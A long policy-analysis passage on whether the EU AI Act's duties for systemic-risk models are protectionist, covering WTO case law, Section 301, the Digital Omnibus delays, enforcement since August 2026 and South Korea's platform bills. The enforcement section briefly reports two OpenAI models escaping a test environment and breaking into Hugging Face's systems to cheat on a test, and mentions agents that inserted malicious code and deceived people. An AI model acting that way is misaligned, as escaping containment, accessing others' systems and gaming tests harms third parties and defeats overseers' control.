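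The EU could still argue that the unequal effect has a cause other than foreign origin. The Dominican Republic required cigarette sellers to post a fixed bond of 5 million pesos, which cost more per packet for firms that sold fewer cigarettes. Honduras said this hurt imports, but in 2005 the Appellate Body rejected its claim because the extra burden came from the importer's market share, not from the cigarettes' foreign origin. A developer above 10^25 FLOP likewise has extra duties because of how it trained its model. Later rulings narrowed the Dominican decision, however, and a panel might not apply it to a threshold that puts almost all the cost on foreign firms.

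### When a legitimate purpose excuses an unequal effect

In 2009 Congress banned flavoured cigarettes, which appealed to young smokers, but exempted menthol. The ban did not mention nationality, but the clove cigarettes it banned came mostly from Indonesia, while most menthol cigarettes were made in America. Cloves had 0.1% of the US market, and a quarter of American smokers used menthols, according to the American Society of International Law's *Cigarettes and Public Health at the WTO*.

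In *US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012), Indonesia complained under the TBT agreement about a US ban on clove cigarettes that exempted menthol. The Appellate Body accepted that reducing youth smoking was a legitimate aim but still found discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *The Tobacco Control Act's Ban of Clove Cigarettes and the WTO* (2012) explains that clove was banned because it masks the harshness of smoke, and menthol does the same. The United States argued that banning menthol could create a black market and overwhelm health services with people trying to quit. The Appellate Body doubted this, since addicted smokers could still buy ordinary cigarettes. The panel had separately rejected Indonesia's claim that the ban restricted trade more than necessary, so the United States lost because of the exemption, not because the ban was too strict.

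The EU would face the problem that menthol posed for the United States in the WTO clove cigarettes case if a European model had the same dangerous abilities as the American models covered by the AI Act but none of their duties. An efficient developer might train such a model with less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission could designate it, but that power might not be enough. Congress had also let the Food and Drug Administration ban menthol later, and the agency had taken no action by the time the United States lost. The EU's defence would depend on whether the Commission used its power against European developers.

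The leading case on the GATS exceptions is *US–Gambling*, which Antigua and Barbuda brought because American laws kept its online casinos from serving American customers. In 2005 the WTO Appellate Body found that three federal laws were "necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order". But the United States had not shown that it applied them even-handedly, because another statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, seemed to let American companies take remote bets on horse races.

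Safety duties for AI fit the Article XIV exceptions at least as well as a gambling ban does. Sekine expects the EU to have the most trouble with the word "necessary". To decide whether a measure is necessary, judges weigh the importance of its aim, how much it contributes to that aim and how much it restricts trade. They then consider whether the government could have used a less restrictive measure. Exempting smaller developers helps the EU because it makes the rule less restrictive, but it also creates the unequal effect that the EU has to justify.

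The United States might propose voluntary testing as a less restrictive measure, but the EU could reply that developers can decline to take part. ICLE wants the EU to negotiate an arrangement to accept assessments done to American standards. In the gambling case, the panel faulted the United States for not negotiating with Antigua first, but the Appellate Body disagreed because the outcome of negotiations is uncertain.

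Most duties for models with systemic risk also restrict trade less than the gambling laws did, since a developer can sell its model while it tests and reports. Soprana (2024), in *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT*, finds potential conflict with both agreements, but this concerns the Act's outright bans, such as the one on social scoring. The EU would have a good defence for its model rules as long as it treated comparable European models the same way.

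A final ruling is unlikely, however. The Appellate Body has had too few members to hear cases since December 2019, because the United States blocked new appointments, arguing that the body had exceeded its powers. A government that loses before a panel can therefore leave the case undecided by appealing. The EU, China, Japan and others use arbitration instead, but the United States has not joined them.

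Even final WTO rulings have had limited effect on the United States. It kept its ban on clove cigarettes and settled with Indonesia in 2014. It never opened its market to Antigua's casinos, although a WTO arbitrator let Antigua retaliate by suspending $21 million a year in protection for American intellectual property. No government appears to have started a formal WTO dispute over the AI Act.

### The Section 301 test

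USTR could avoid the questions of classification and likeness by calling the Act "unreasonable" under Section 301, and the EU would then have no Article XIV defence. USTR also has a reason not to allege a GATS breach, because under the statute such a claim would go to the WTO.

ICLE's estimate of more than $450 million a year would probably meet the burden requirement. Collecting that sum at the 25% rate that USTR chose for French goods in 2020 would require tariffs on about $1.8 billion of European exports. But the estimate covers the whole Act, and the Digital Omnibus has postponed the high-risk rules, which probably account for much of the total. The obligations for models with systemic risk would alone justify far smaller tariffs.

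Unfairness would be harder to show convincingly. Congress told officials to weigh the opportunities that foreign firms have in the United States, and this factor favors the EU because a large European developer has similar duties in California. USTR's best argument would be that the possible fines are far higher in the EU.

The statute's wording therefore gives the EU little protection, and the decision to open a case would be mostly political. ICLE, which supplies much of the evidence for such a case, opposes retaliatory tariffs because American consumers and companies would pay for them. It recommends listing the Act as a trade barrier, negotiating, and using WTO dispute settlement where a violation is clear.

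### How the AI duties compare with digital taxes and the DMA

Digital services taxes and the DMA have both drawn tariff threats. The AI duties also tend to fall on American companies, but they differ in other ways that bear on protectionism.

| | Digital services tax | DMA | AI Act's systemic-risk duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does money go to the state? | Yes, every year | Only from fines | Only from fines |
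| Do local rivals gain? | Some, because they pay no tax | Yes, through access to data and platforms, but so do American rivals | Little |
| Does the rule cover a local firm? | Few: one French group out of 27 in France | None with a European parent | Probably Mistral |
| Does the United States regulate the same thing? | Not federally; Maryland taxes digital advertising | Partly, through court orders | Partly, through state laws and voluntary federal review |
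| Does the threshold track harm? | No | Partly, through user numbers | Partly, through training compute |

The clearest difference between AI safety rules and a digital tax is that the EU's budget doesn't depend on AI fines. If the rules turned out not to improve safety, officials could drop them without having to replace lost revenue.

The DMA's data-sharing rules, which help rivals, prompted Greer's complaint about forced technology transfer. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to give documents to regulators and to companies that build on their models, but it doesn't require them to help competitors. The possible exception is the requirement to publish a summary of training data, which applies to all general-purpose models, including European ones. NFTC reports concern that the summary could expose trade secrets.

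European developers could still gain indirectly if American companies released models late in Europe or not at all. A customer who can't get the newest American model might choose Mistral, or might use an older American model instead. Mistral also has to meet the same requirements if its models are above the threshold.

A government has trouble calling a foreign safety rule a pretext when it worries about the same risk. The law firm Steptoe reported in May 2026 that the Trump administration was again exploring ways to coordinate with the EU on AI safety, including the vetting of new models. Steptoe attributed this to the release of Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual hacking ability. But the history of the DMA suggests that sharing a concern offers a foreign rule only limited protection from that charge. American judges had ordered Apple and Google to do some of the things the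 DMA requires, and Washington still objected to the EU's version.

Training compute is a better proxy for danger than revenue because it reflects something about the model and not just its owner, but it is still imprecise. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, beat the original GPT-4 on most benchmarks with roughly a sixth of the training compute. V3 was below the EU threshold, while GPT-4 was above it. Since the developer that benefited was Chinese, this looks like a defect in the proxy rather than protection for European firms.

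If protectionism means helping domestic firms at foreigners' expense, the rows on local rivals and local coverage should count most. On both, the AI duties look less protectionist than the DMA or the French tax. The coverage result depends heavily on one company, Mistral, and would change if its models were below the threshold or the EU raised the threshold.

### Evidence of motive

Trade judges prefer to infer a rule's purpose from its contents. In a dispute over Chilean alcohol taxes, the Appellate Body looked for purposes "objectively manifested in the design, architecture and structure of the measure" (quoted in *Purpose in Non-Discrimination Obligations and Exceptions*). USTR isn't bound by that approach, and its report on France relied heavily on politicians' remarks. Lobbying records and speeches may therefore matter more in a USTR investigation than in a WTO dispute.

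Opposition from European governments on behalf of their own AI companies suggests that lawmakers did not write the model rules to protect those companies. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy tried to replace binding rules for the largest models with codes of conduct. They feared that the rules would hold back European AI companies, especially Mistral, which was then seven months old, and Germany's Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and owned shares in it. The binding rules survived, and in February 2024 Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that the argument for supporting a European champion had also benefited Microsoft.

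Large European companies kept opposing parts of the Act after it passed. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, the chip-equipment maker ASML and Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause. Mistral still signed the code of practice for model developers that month, while Meta refused. A company may oppose a rule even if it hurts competitors more, so this opposition doesn't rule out a protective motive. But it is better evidence against one than official assurances are, because these companies were using their own money and political influence to weaken the rules.

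European governments have also sought relief that would mainly help local firms, which supports the American charge of protectionism. The most damaging example is French and German interest in a higher compute threshold, which could have exempted Mistral. But the EU had not raised the threshold by July 2026, so the proposal is evidence about the two governments' motives, not about the Act as it stands.

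The Digital Omnibus extended the Act's relief for small businesses to "small mid-caps", companies slightly above the usual limit for small firms, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*. NFTC had warned in 2025 that the package would create a two-tier system with large American providers in the stricter tier. This partly happened, but American companies of the same size also qualify for the relief.

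The EU's policy of "tech sovereignty", which aims to reduce its dependence on foreign technology, supports the charge of protectionism much more strongly. The Commission has planned a Cloud and AI Development Act to triple the EU's own cloud capacity within seven years. Steptoe wrote in May 2026 that the law might include rules favouring European providers in public contracts. American companies hold more than 70% of the EU cloud market. According to NFTC, the Commission had confirmed to industry that it intended to reserve part of the public-sector market for EU providers.

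France already does something similar. Its SecNumCloud certificate, which cloud companies need for some government contracts involving sensitive data, requires a headquarters in the EU and European ownership, which is de jure discrimination. ICLE alleges a GATS breach only over similar requirements in a draft EU certification scheme for cloud services, not over the AI Act. According to NFTC, officials removed those requirements from the draft in March 2024 but might bring them back through another law.

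The European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), a resolution of 20 May, calls on the Commission to prioritise EU-based providers when governments buy critical services, while keeping access open to "like-minded" foreign providers that meet EU requirements. The same resolution calls for the AI Act to serve as an international benchmark, and states that the EU's approach can become "a competitive advantage" if other countries accept it.

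The resolution has no legal force, and a text from 2026 is weak evidence of what lawmakers wanted in 2023. The resolution also asks the Commission to use WTO rules to keep differences in AI regulation from becoming unjustified barriers. But it helps USTR present the safety rules and the purchasing preferences as one programme. That argument would be much stronger if the EU made compliance with the AI Act a condition for those preferences, or let European firms comply on easier terms.

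American pressure is one reason for the sovereignty policy. Threats meant to end discrimination against American firms have increased support for rules that openly discriminate against them. Steptoe traces European fears of a "kill switch", with which Washington could cut off American technology, to the tariff threats over Greenland. It adds that US sanctions on European officials, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner behind the DMA, showed that Washington was willing to fight over technology. After the United States sanctioned the International Criminal Court in The Hague and the court had to give up American digital services, Amsterdam began looking for alternatives to American software.

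## What trade pressure has changed in the EU's AI rules

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by a year or more, while Washington was threatening tariffs over other European digital laws. The timing gives some reason to suspect that trade pressure changed the rules, but the duties that fall most heavily on American developers took effect on schedule, and American officials have said much less about the AI Act than about the Digital Markets Act.

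### What American officials have said about the Act

Velliet (2026), in *Trump II vs. Digital Governance*, a study for the French Institute of International Relations, lists the AI Act among the European laws that Washington opposes, but it doesn't seem to be one of the main targets. Velliet analysed posts on X in which American officials and members of Congress criticised European digital rules between January 2025 and February 2026. More than 60% cited censorship or free speech, which are mostly complaints about the Digital Services Act (DSA). The State Department also told its European embassies to lobby against the DSA, and in December 2025 it barred five people from the United States: Thierry Breton and four campaigners against online disinformation and hate speech.

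Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry, but the European laws he named were the DSA and the EU's privacy law, not the AI Act. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft code of practice, a voluntary document that shows model developers how to comply with the AI Act.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, publicly criticised the EU's AI code on 30 July, three days after the Turnberry trade deal. He said American companies were being forced to sign it to get access to the European market (Bertuzzi, 2025, *Forcing AI companies to sign EU AI code is 'unfortunate'*). A former EU policymaker strongly disputed that claim.

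The administration also opposes AI regulation at home, including in Utah, which has no rival to OpenAI to protect, so its objection to the European rules can't be only about discrimination. According to Velliet, it backed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected by 99 votes to 1, and then pressed legislators in Utah and Ohio to drop their bills.

On 31 March 2026 USTR (2026) sent Trump and Congress its annual report on foreign trade barriers. The report lists the AI Act as a barrier, as the 2025 edition did, and adds the AI policies of five other jurisdictions, according to *Trump's Updated "Special Book"*, which St. Louis (2026) wrote for the consumer group Public Citizen. Most of the additions have little to do with safety. For example, USTR objects to Japan's subsidies for domestic AI capacity and to public purchasing rules in South Korea and Ecuador. St. Louis is a critic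 of these reports, but the examples suggest that USTR is at least as concerned about governments building up local AI industries as about safety duties.

A listing has no legal effect, and USTR lists many rules, including the Dominican Republic's rules on plastic straws and halal certification in several Muslim countries. It can still matter, because Trump held up a copy of the 2025 edition when he announced his "reciprocal" tariffs. But American technology companies have other priorities. The opening summary of CCIA's (2026) statement welcoming the new report highlights digital services taxes, platform regulation, restrictions on data and cloud services, media quotas and payments to news publishers, but no AI rules.

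### Whether any trade action has named the Act

No trade pressure appears to have changed the EU's AI rules by early December 2026. In May, USTR's *Section 301 Investigations* listed cases on forced labour, factory overcapacity, China's compliance with an earlier trade deal, and Brazil's digital and other policies, plus a petition about South Korea's treatment of the online retailer Coupang. In July, 25 members of Congress wrote to Trump asking for a case against the DMA and the DSA, according to *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

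*Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices* (Superville and Binkley, 2026) reported that Trump's own announcement that month was about fines, which he predicted would "be entirely reversed". They included no AI Act fines on model developers, because the Commission didn't yet have the power to impose any.

American think tanks that support a Section 301 case haven't put AI rules at the centre of it either. ITIF's *Trump Admin Is Right to Use Section 301* (2026) named the DMA as the grievance. In late October Balbontin and Nagrath (2026), in *Comments of ITIF*, again told USTR that EU practices merited an investigation. They listed Brazil's digital markets bill, Indonesia's copyright law and South Korean bills on delivery platforms as emerging barriers, although Nagrath had published a long critique of the AI Act the month before.

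The Act is still exposed, because Washington could decide that the EU's August 2025 promise on digital trade barriers covers AI rules.

### How developers responded to the code of practice

Independent experts drafted the code for the AI Office with comments from about a thousand participants, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all developers of general-purpose models, while a chapter on safety and security is for those whose models have systemic risk. The code adds no legal duties, but signing it gives a company a recognised way to show compliance. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means, and the Commission said they could expect more questions.

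The first list of signatories, published on 1 August 2025, had about 25 companies that accepted the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and Mistral. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow AI development in Europe if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets.

Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and called the copyright provisions an overreach. This suggests that the safety duties were not the main objection. Leading developers had already published their own safety policies by then, so the safety chapter probably required less new work than the rest.

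Meta refused to sign any part of the code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and contained measures that "go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". He also pointed to the European companies that had asked for a pause that month. Meta must still comply with the Act.

By August 2025, four of the twelve developers on Epoch AI's list of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP had signed the code in full (Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI), xAI had signed part of it, and Meta had refused. The other six, including all three Chinese developers, weren't listed as signatories. Most of the companies that accepted the code were American, which is some evidence that American developers didn't find it intolerable.

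Kratsios could reply that the companies that signed the code had no real choice, and he would be partly right. The duties are compulsory for anyone who sells a model in the EU, and the code only affects how a company proves that it meets them. But all product rules are compulsory for sellers, and Meta kept its access to the market after refusing to sign.

The American letter of April 2025 doesn't seem to have changed much. It may have helped delay the code, though the drafters were already struggling with the volume of comments. The final code kept its safety chapter.

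### What the Digital Omnibus delayed and kept

On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, which covered privacy, data and cybersecurity law as well as the AI Act. The rules for high-risk AI would apply six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that technical standards and guidance were ready, rather than on fixed dates. They would apply by a final deadline at the latest.

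Parliament and the national governments disliked the trigger because companies wouldn't have known when to be ready. In May 2026 negotiators agreed to use the final deadlines as fixed dates. They needed to finish quickly because the original rules for many high-risk systems would otherwise have applied from 2 August.

| AI Act rules | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 | Unchanged |
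| Telling users about chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | August 2026 | December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

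The delay to the high-risk rules is 16 months for stand-alone systems and 12 months for AI inside products. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) gives the two new dates. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), from the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes the new ban and the shorter grace period for marking.

The ban made the Act stricter, and it was the only new prohibition in a package meant to lighten the rules. Lawmakers added it because Grok, a chatbot from the American company xAI, had produced sexualised pictures of real people at users' request. When the scandal broke, Washington was already fighting the EU over its fine on X, Musk's social network.

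### Why the EU delayed the high-risk rules

The timing is the first reason to suspect American influence. On 4 July 2025 a Commission spokesman ruled out any pause or grace period for the AI Act, but four and a half months later the Commission proposed one. Between those dates, the EU and the United States reached the Turnberry deal, and Trump threatened countries that regulated American technology companies. In November a senior EU official told the Financial Times that the Commission had been discussing changes to the Act with the Trump administration.

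But European pressure for a delay was also strong in the same months, and it had begun earlier. Before Trump's re-election, Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, had criticised the burden of EU technology rules in a 2024 report on competitiveness, which the Commission adopted as a guide to its economic policy. The heads of large European companies asked for a pause in the high-risk rules in July 2025, and Draghi did the same in September. Several governments were sympathetic.

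The practical preparations were also late. The Commission had asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver the technical standards for high-risk systems by April 2025, and they missed the deadline by a wide margin. A company could in theory comply without the standards by working out what "appropriate" accuracy or human oversight meant, but it would have had to guess what regulators would accept. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which authority would be the contact point for supervision, according to Yicai.

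Velliet concludes that the weight of American influence against Europe's own priorities is "hard to untangle". The package's contents offer a little evidence that the Commission was not acting mainly to please Washington. If it had been, one would expect relief for the companies Washington speaks for, but the package did not delay the rules on models with systemic risk, where the American share is highest. It delayed the high-risk rules, which cover European firms of every size. The trigger that the Commission first proposed also depended on standards, which suggests that the missing standards were at least part of the real reason for the delay.

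One weakness of this argument is that the EU might have kept the model rules whatever Washington wanted. Those rules had applied since August 2025, so relief would have meant suspending a law in force, which is much harder to justify than postponing a future date. Model developers also had the code, while suppliers of high-risk systems had nothing comparable. American suppliers of high-risk systems benefit from the delay too.

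The EU would most likely have postponed the high-risk rules under a friendlier American president too, though perhaps less quickly. European companies didn't get everything they wanted either. Their July 2025 letter had also asked for a pause in the rules for AI models, which the EU did not grant.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand documents from model developers, evaluate their models and request access to them, order corrections and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's access to the EU market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For a large American company, losing the European market for a model could cost more than a fine.

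The unit that evaluates models had 36 people when these powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). That would be three people for each of the twelve developers in Epoch's mid-2025 count, but the unit has more to cover because more models have crossed the threshold since then.

According to Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions about their additional duties. Mätzler describes supervision before August as very cooperative. By the time of the requests, the AI Office expected companies to have their documents ready and to have either signed the code or found another way to comply. It also opened channels for complaints from the public, for whistleblowers and for companies that build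 on other developers' models.

In July, just before the start date, two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test they were taking. Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post, and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Yicai). It isn't clear that those powers would have helped. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the break-in fell into a legal grey area, according to New York Times reporting summarised in Uuk (2026), *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.

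The criticism continued in the autumn. Axel Voss, a German conservative and an ally of Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The New York Times reported that the AI safety unit had about 40 people and that limits on staff and money had hampered enforcement. It also reported that von der Leyen and her commissioners hadn't decided whether to regulate more strictly, because they feared economic and geopolitical harm if other countries didn't follow.

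### Repeal, delay, non-enforcement or resistance

Trade pressure can affect a rule in four ways. A government can repeal the rule, postpone it, or keep it on the books but quietly not enforce it. The pressure can also backfire, leading politicians who might have compromised to defend the rule because a foreign government attacked it.

Governments have repealed several digital services taxes, but the EU has not repealed any of the AI Act's duties on the most capable models. The nearest case is a separate proposal on AI liability, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI systems to win compensation. The Commission announced in February 2025, on the day of Vance's speech in Paris, that it would withdraw the proposal. It had prepared its work programme before that day, and it said that governments and Parliament were unlikely to agree on the text. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner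 responsible for technology, denied that American pressure was the reason. Voss, who was steering the proposal through Parliament, objected to the withdrawal, and he still argues that the EU neglects AI liability.

The evidence shows delay most clearly. The high-risk rules were delayed for the mixture of reasons above. Delays to single decisions are more worrying, because they need no vote and leave little trace. Velliet reports that the Commission put off its DMA fines on Apple and Meta in spring 2025 as trade talks were about to begin. That September, trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič held up the decision on Google's advertising business against the advice of competition commissioner Teresa Ribera. Nobody has reported anything similar for the AI Act, but the same Commission enforces it.

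Quiet non-enforcement is the hardest to detect this early. The Commission doesn't seem to have fined a model developer yet, but four months is too short a time to conclude much from that. Under the DMA, the first fines came 13 months after the duties began to apply, and at that pace the first AI fine would come around September 2027. A long period without fines after that would be more suspicious, particularly if the AI Office had found breaches and not acted on them. Its small staff could also cause such a delay without any pressure from Washington. One way to tell whether staffing or pressure was the cause would be to check whether the AI Office moved faster against Mistral or a Chinese developer than against an American one with similar problems.

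The pressure also seems to have stiffened resistance. Von der Leyen told Parliament in September 2025 that Europe "will always decide for itself", and some members of Parliament want to move enforcement of digital laws from the Commission to an independent agency that foreign governments would find harder to pressure. In autumn 2026 Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition, and said the EU would go on enforcing its own rules (Uuk).

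American pressure probably explains only part of this. Virkkunen cited that summer's cases of AI agents that escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people, and Voss was also reacting to hacking incidents. Those events would have strengthened the case for enforcement even if Washington had said nothing. The idea of an independent agency is a better example of the effect of that pressure, because its supporters complain specifically about pressure on the Commission. However, the idea grew out of disputes over the DMA and the DSA.

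### Whether concessions invite further demands

Velliet argues that the EU should hold firm because relaxing the rules under pressure would show foreign governments that European law is negotiable. By this reasoning, threats are easy to make, and a government that wins concessions with one has good reason to try again. European companies would also face more uncertainty, since they couldn't tell which rules would survive the next round of talks.

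The US has sometimes made new demands or raised tariffs after other governments moved to ease their rules, duties or taxes. The Commission proposed the Omnibus on 19 November 2025, and five days later US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick came to Brussels and asked for softer digital rules in return for lower steel tariffs. On 20 May 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to remove import duties on American goods. Reuters' *USTR welcomes EU progress on trade deal* (2026) reports that USTR welcomed the step the same day but said Brussels also needed to deal with non-tariff barriers and regulatory matters. Canada repealed its digital tax, and the US raised its tariff on Canadian goods a month later.

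None of these is quite a case of a concession prompting a new demand. The Americans had complained about the DMA long before the Omnibus, which didn't change it. The regulatory matters that USTR raised in May were already in the 2025 trade deal, so USTR was asking the EU to keep a promise, at least as USTR understood it. Washington justified the higher tariff on Canada mainly by citing fentanyl.

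Governments that refused US demands have also faced further ones. The EU left the DMA unchanged and Britain kept its digital tax, and both still faced new threats in 2026. If Washington makes new demands whether or not a government gives way, demands that follow a concession don't show that the concession caused them.

Whether a concession ends a complaint probably depends on the kind of demand it answers. If a government repeals a tax, the complaint about that tax ends. A demand to soften "digital rules" can continue after any concession, because there is always another rule or fine to object to. The AI Act could fall under a demand of that kind, and the Omnibus didn't end American criticism of the Act. Nagrath's critique came out four months after the May agreement.

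The argument against yielding to trade pressure is strongest for decisions in individual cases. After Šefčovič held up the Google advertising fine in September 2025, the Commission imposed it within days, and Trump threatened a Section 301 case. The delay did not prevent the threat, and it showed Washington that trade officials could interrupt an enforcement decision. The AI Office would run the same risk if it postponed its first case against an American developer to protect a trade negotiation.

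## Whether other countries still copy the rules

An EU rule costs American companies more if other countries copy it, and Broadbent and colleagues give this as a reason to act against the DMA. Copying matters just as much to people who want AI safety rules. If tariff threats deter other governments from copying the AI Act, it could stay in force in the EU but have little influence elsewhere.

### Two ways an EU rule spreads

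Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named the spread of EU rules the "Brussels effect" in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. Bradford describes two routes. On one, companies apply an EU rule to their business worldwide although only the EU requires it. This is likely under five conditions:

- The EU market is so large that companies would rather comply than leave.
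- EU regulators have the expertise and the sanctions to enforce the rule.
- The rule is stricter than those of other countries, so a company that meets it usually meets theirs too.
- The rule attaches to something that can't move. A bank can shift capital abroad to escape a regulation, but a phone maker can't move its European customers.
- It is easier to sell one version everywhere than to make a separate one for Europe.

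The last condition often fails. Apple switched its new iPhones to the USB-C port worldwide after the EU made that port compulsory. But when the DMA required rival app stores on iPhones, Apple allowed them only in the EU. Japanese users got them in December 2025, when a Japanese law required it.

Many of the AI Act's duties for the most capable models seem to have effects outside Europe. A developer usually trains one model and sells it in many countries, so a safety test before the European release also benefits customers in Brazil. The developer also can't protect a model's weights from theft only in Europe. Other duties don't help other countries in the same way. Incident reports go to the AI Office, and a Brazilian regulator has no right to see them.

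There is little evidence yet of how companies behave. According to Euronews' *How the EU AI Act is reshaping company rules* (2026), researchers found that nearly half of the companies that cite the AI Act in their governance disclosures have no legal duty to follow it. This suggests some influence, but citing a law is easy, and a company may do it to reassure investors without changing how it tests its models.

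Governments also write EU-style rules into their own laws. Using an existing text saves drafting work, and local companies that already comply with the rules in Europe may want their competitors to face the same costs. Many countries have done this with the EU's privacy law.

Tariffs can directly block governments from copying the rules, but not companies from following them voluntarily, because tariffs punish a country's exporters for what its government did. If a company chooses to test its models to European standards everywhere, no foreign government has done anything to retaliate against. Washington can put pressure on companies in other ways. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission warned more than a dozen technology companies that weakening Americans' privacy or security to satisfy foreign laws might break American law. But that warning was about censorship and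 encryption, and safety testing doesn't weaken privacy or security. A threat could also stop both governments and companies from adopting a rule by making the EU drop it, but the EU hasn't dropped its requirements for the most capable models.

### South Korea's platform bills

South Korea is the most useful case because it depends heavily on trade with the United States and, in the same few years, considered both a platform law like the DMA and an AI law with some features of the AI Act.

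South Korea's competition regulator, the Korea Fair Trade Commission (KFTC), announced in December 2023 that it wanted a law to designate dominant platforms in advance. It postponed the plan two months later after objections from Korean technology companies and the US Chamber of Commerce. In September 2024 it proposed amending the existing competition law instead. ProMarket's *The Future of the Online Platform Regulation Act in South Korea* (2025) explains that many Korean academics and companies saw no need for rules like the DMA, because Korean platforms compete strongly in markets such as online retail. A conflict between the KFTC and the National Assembly caused further delay. The DMA-style plan therefore already faced domestic opposition and delays before Trump returned to office.

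South Korea's June 2025 election should have revived the country's platform legislation. The Democratic Party, which supported the legislation, then held both the presidency and a majority in the Assembly, and it was working on two bills. The monopoly bill would have restricted the largest platforms, much as the EU's Digital Markets Act does, and the fairness bill would have capped fees and protected the shops that sell through platforms.

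That summer, 43 Republican House members called the legislation excessive regulation of American technology companies (Asia Business Daily, *43 Republican House Members Send Letter to Trump Trade Team*). On 17 July the party and the KFTC agreed to go ahead with the fairness bill but postpone the monopoly bill because of American trade concerns (Lee, 2025, *South Korea's ruling party, KFTC meet on platform bills*). Two weeks later Trump announced a trade deal that set the tariff on Korean goods at 15%, instead of the 25% he had threatened.

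In the White House's *Joint Fact Sheet on President Donald J. Trump's Meeting* (2025), published on 13 November, the United States and South Korea promised that American companies would not face discrimination or "unnecessary barriers" in digital policy, including network fees and platform rules. Network fees are payments that Korean internet providers want from heavy users of their networks, such as Netflix. Park (2025), writing in a Korean newspaper, expected the Korean government to shelve the platform law. Days later, the head of the Korea Fair Trade Commission acknowledged that new platform legislation would be difficult given American trade policy, according to IANS's *Online platform legislation 'difficult' amid US trade issues* (2025).

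On 9 December a member of the ruling party introduced a new version of the fairness bill, as CCIA's *Korea's Proposal on the Fairness of Online Platform Intermediary Transactions* (2026) records. The bill had a strong domestic motive. In 2024 two Korean shopping platforms, TMON and WeMakePrice, failed to pay their sellers, which affected 56,000 sellers and 470,000 buyers and caused losses of about ₩1.5 trillion (roughly $1 billion). *Where Sovereignty Meets Statecraft*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that legislators had discussed removing the fee cap and taking the words "Online Platform" out of the title. A new title would not affect shopkeepers, so the main purpose of the change was presumably to make the bill less conspicuous in Washington.

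The postponement of Korea's monopoly bill is the best-documented case of American trade pressure stopping a country from copying an EU digital rule. But the bill already had powerful Korean opponents, who had stopped a similar plan in 2024 without any tariff threat, so the pressure might have failed against a more popular bill.

### Coupang

Coupang is South Korea's largest online retailer and makes nearly all its sales there, but its parent company is American. In November 2025, Coupang discovered that a former employee had taken customer data. Korean authorities said the breach exposed the details of more than 33 million customers.

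On 22 January 2026, Greenoaks and Altimeter, two American investment firms with more than $1.5 billion in Coupang shares, asked USTR to open a Section 301 case. Their *Petition for Relief Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974* (2026) argues that the former employee downloaded data from only about 3,000 accounts, that more than a dozen Korean agencies investigated the company in response, and that the government had treated Korean and Chinese companies far more gently after similar breaches. The investors wanted tariffs on Korean goods and restrictions on Korean services. They also cited the November promise not to discriminate, a political commitment with no legal force made less than ten weeks earlier.

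USTR had to accept or reject the petition by 8 March, and the investors withdrew it the next day. According to Hong (2026), in *U.S. investors withdraw Coupang 'Section 301' petition, but dispute with Korea continues*, they said USTR intended to open a broader investigation that might make a case about one company redundant. This explanation is not entirely convincing, because the cases USTR opened that week concerned factory overcapacity and forced labour, not data protection. USTR may have let the investors know it didn't want the petition, but there is no public evidence of that. The investors said they would continue a separate claim against the Korean government, reportedly through international arbitration.

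The dispute grew after the withdrawal. In June South Korea's privacy regulator fined Coupang a record ₩624.7 billion (about $403 million). On 1 July the House Judiciary Committee accused Seoul of violating its trade agreement with the United States (*New Report Exposes South Korea's Discriminatory Attacks on American-owned Businesses*, 2026). The Korean foreign ministry replied that the committee had relied only on Coupang's claims (Kim, *South Korea disputes US congressional report claiming discrimination against Seattle-based Coupang*, 2026). A White House official also called the investigations discriminatory, and the Korean ambassador said both governments wanted to keep the matter from straining their relations (Yonhap, *Korea, US share need to 'stably' manage Coupang issue*, 2026).

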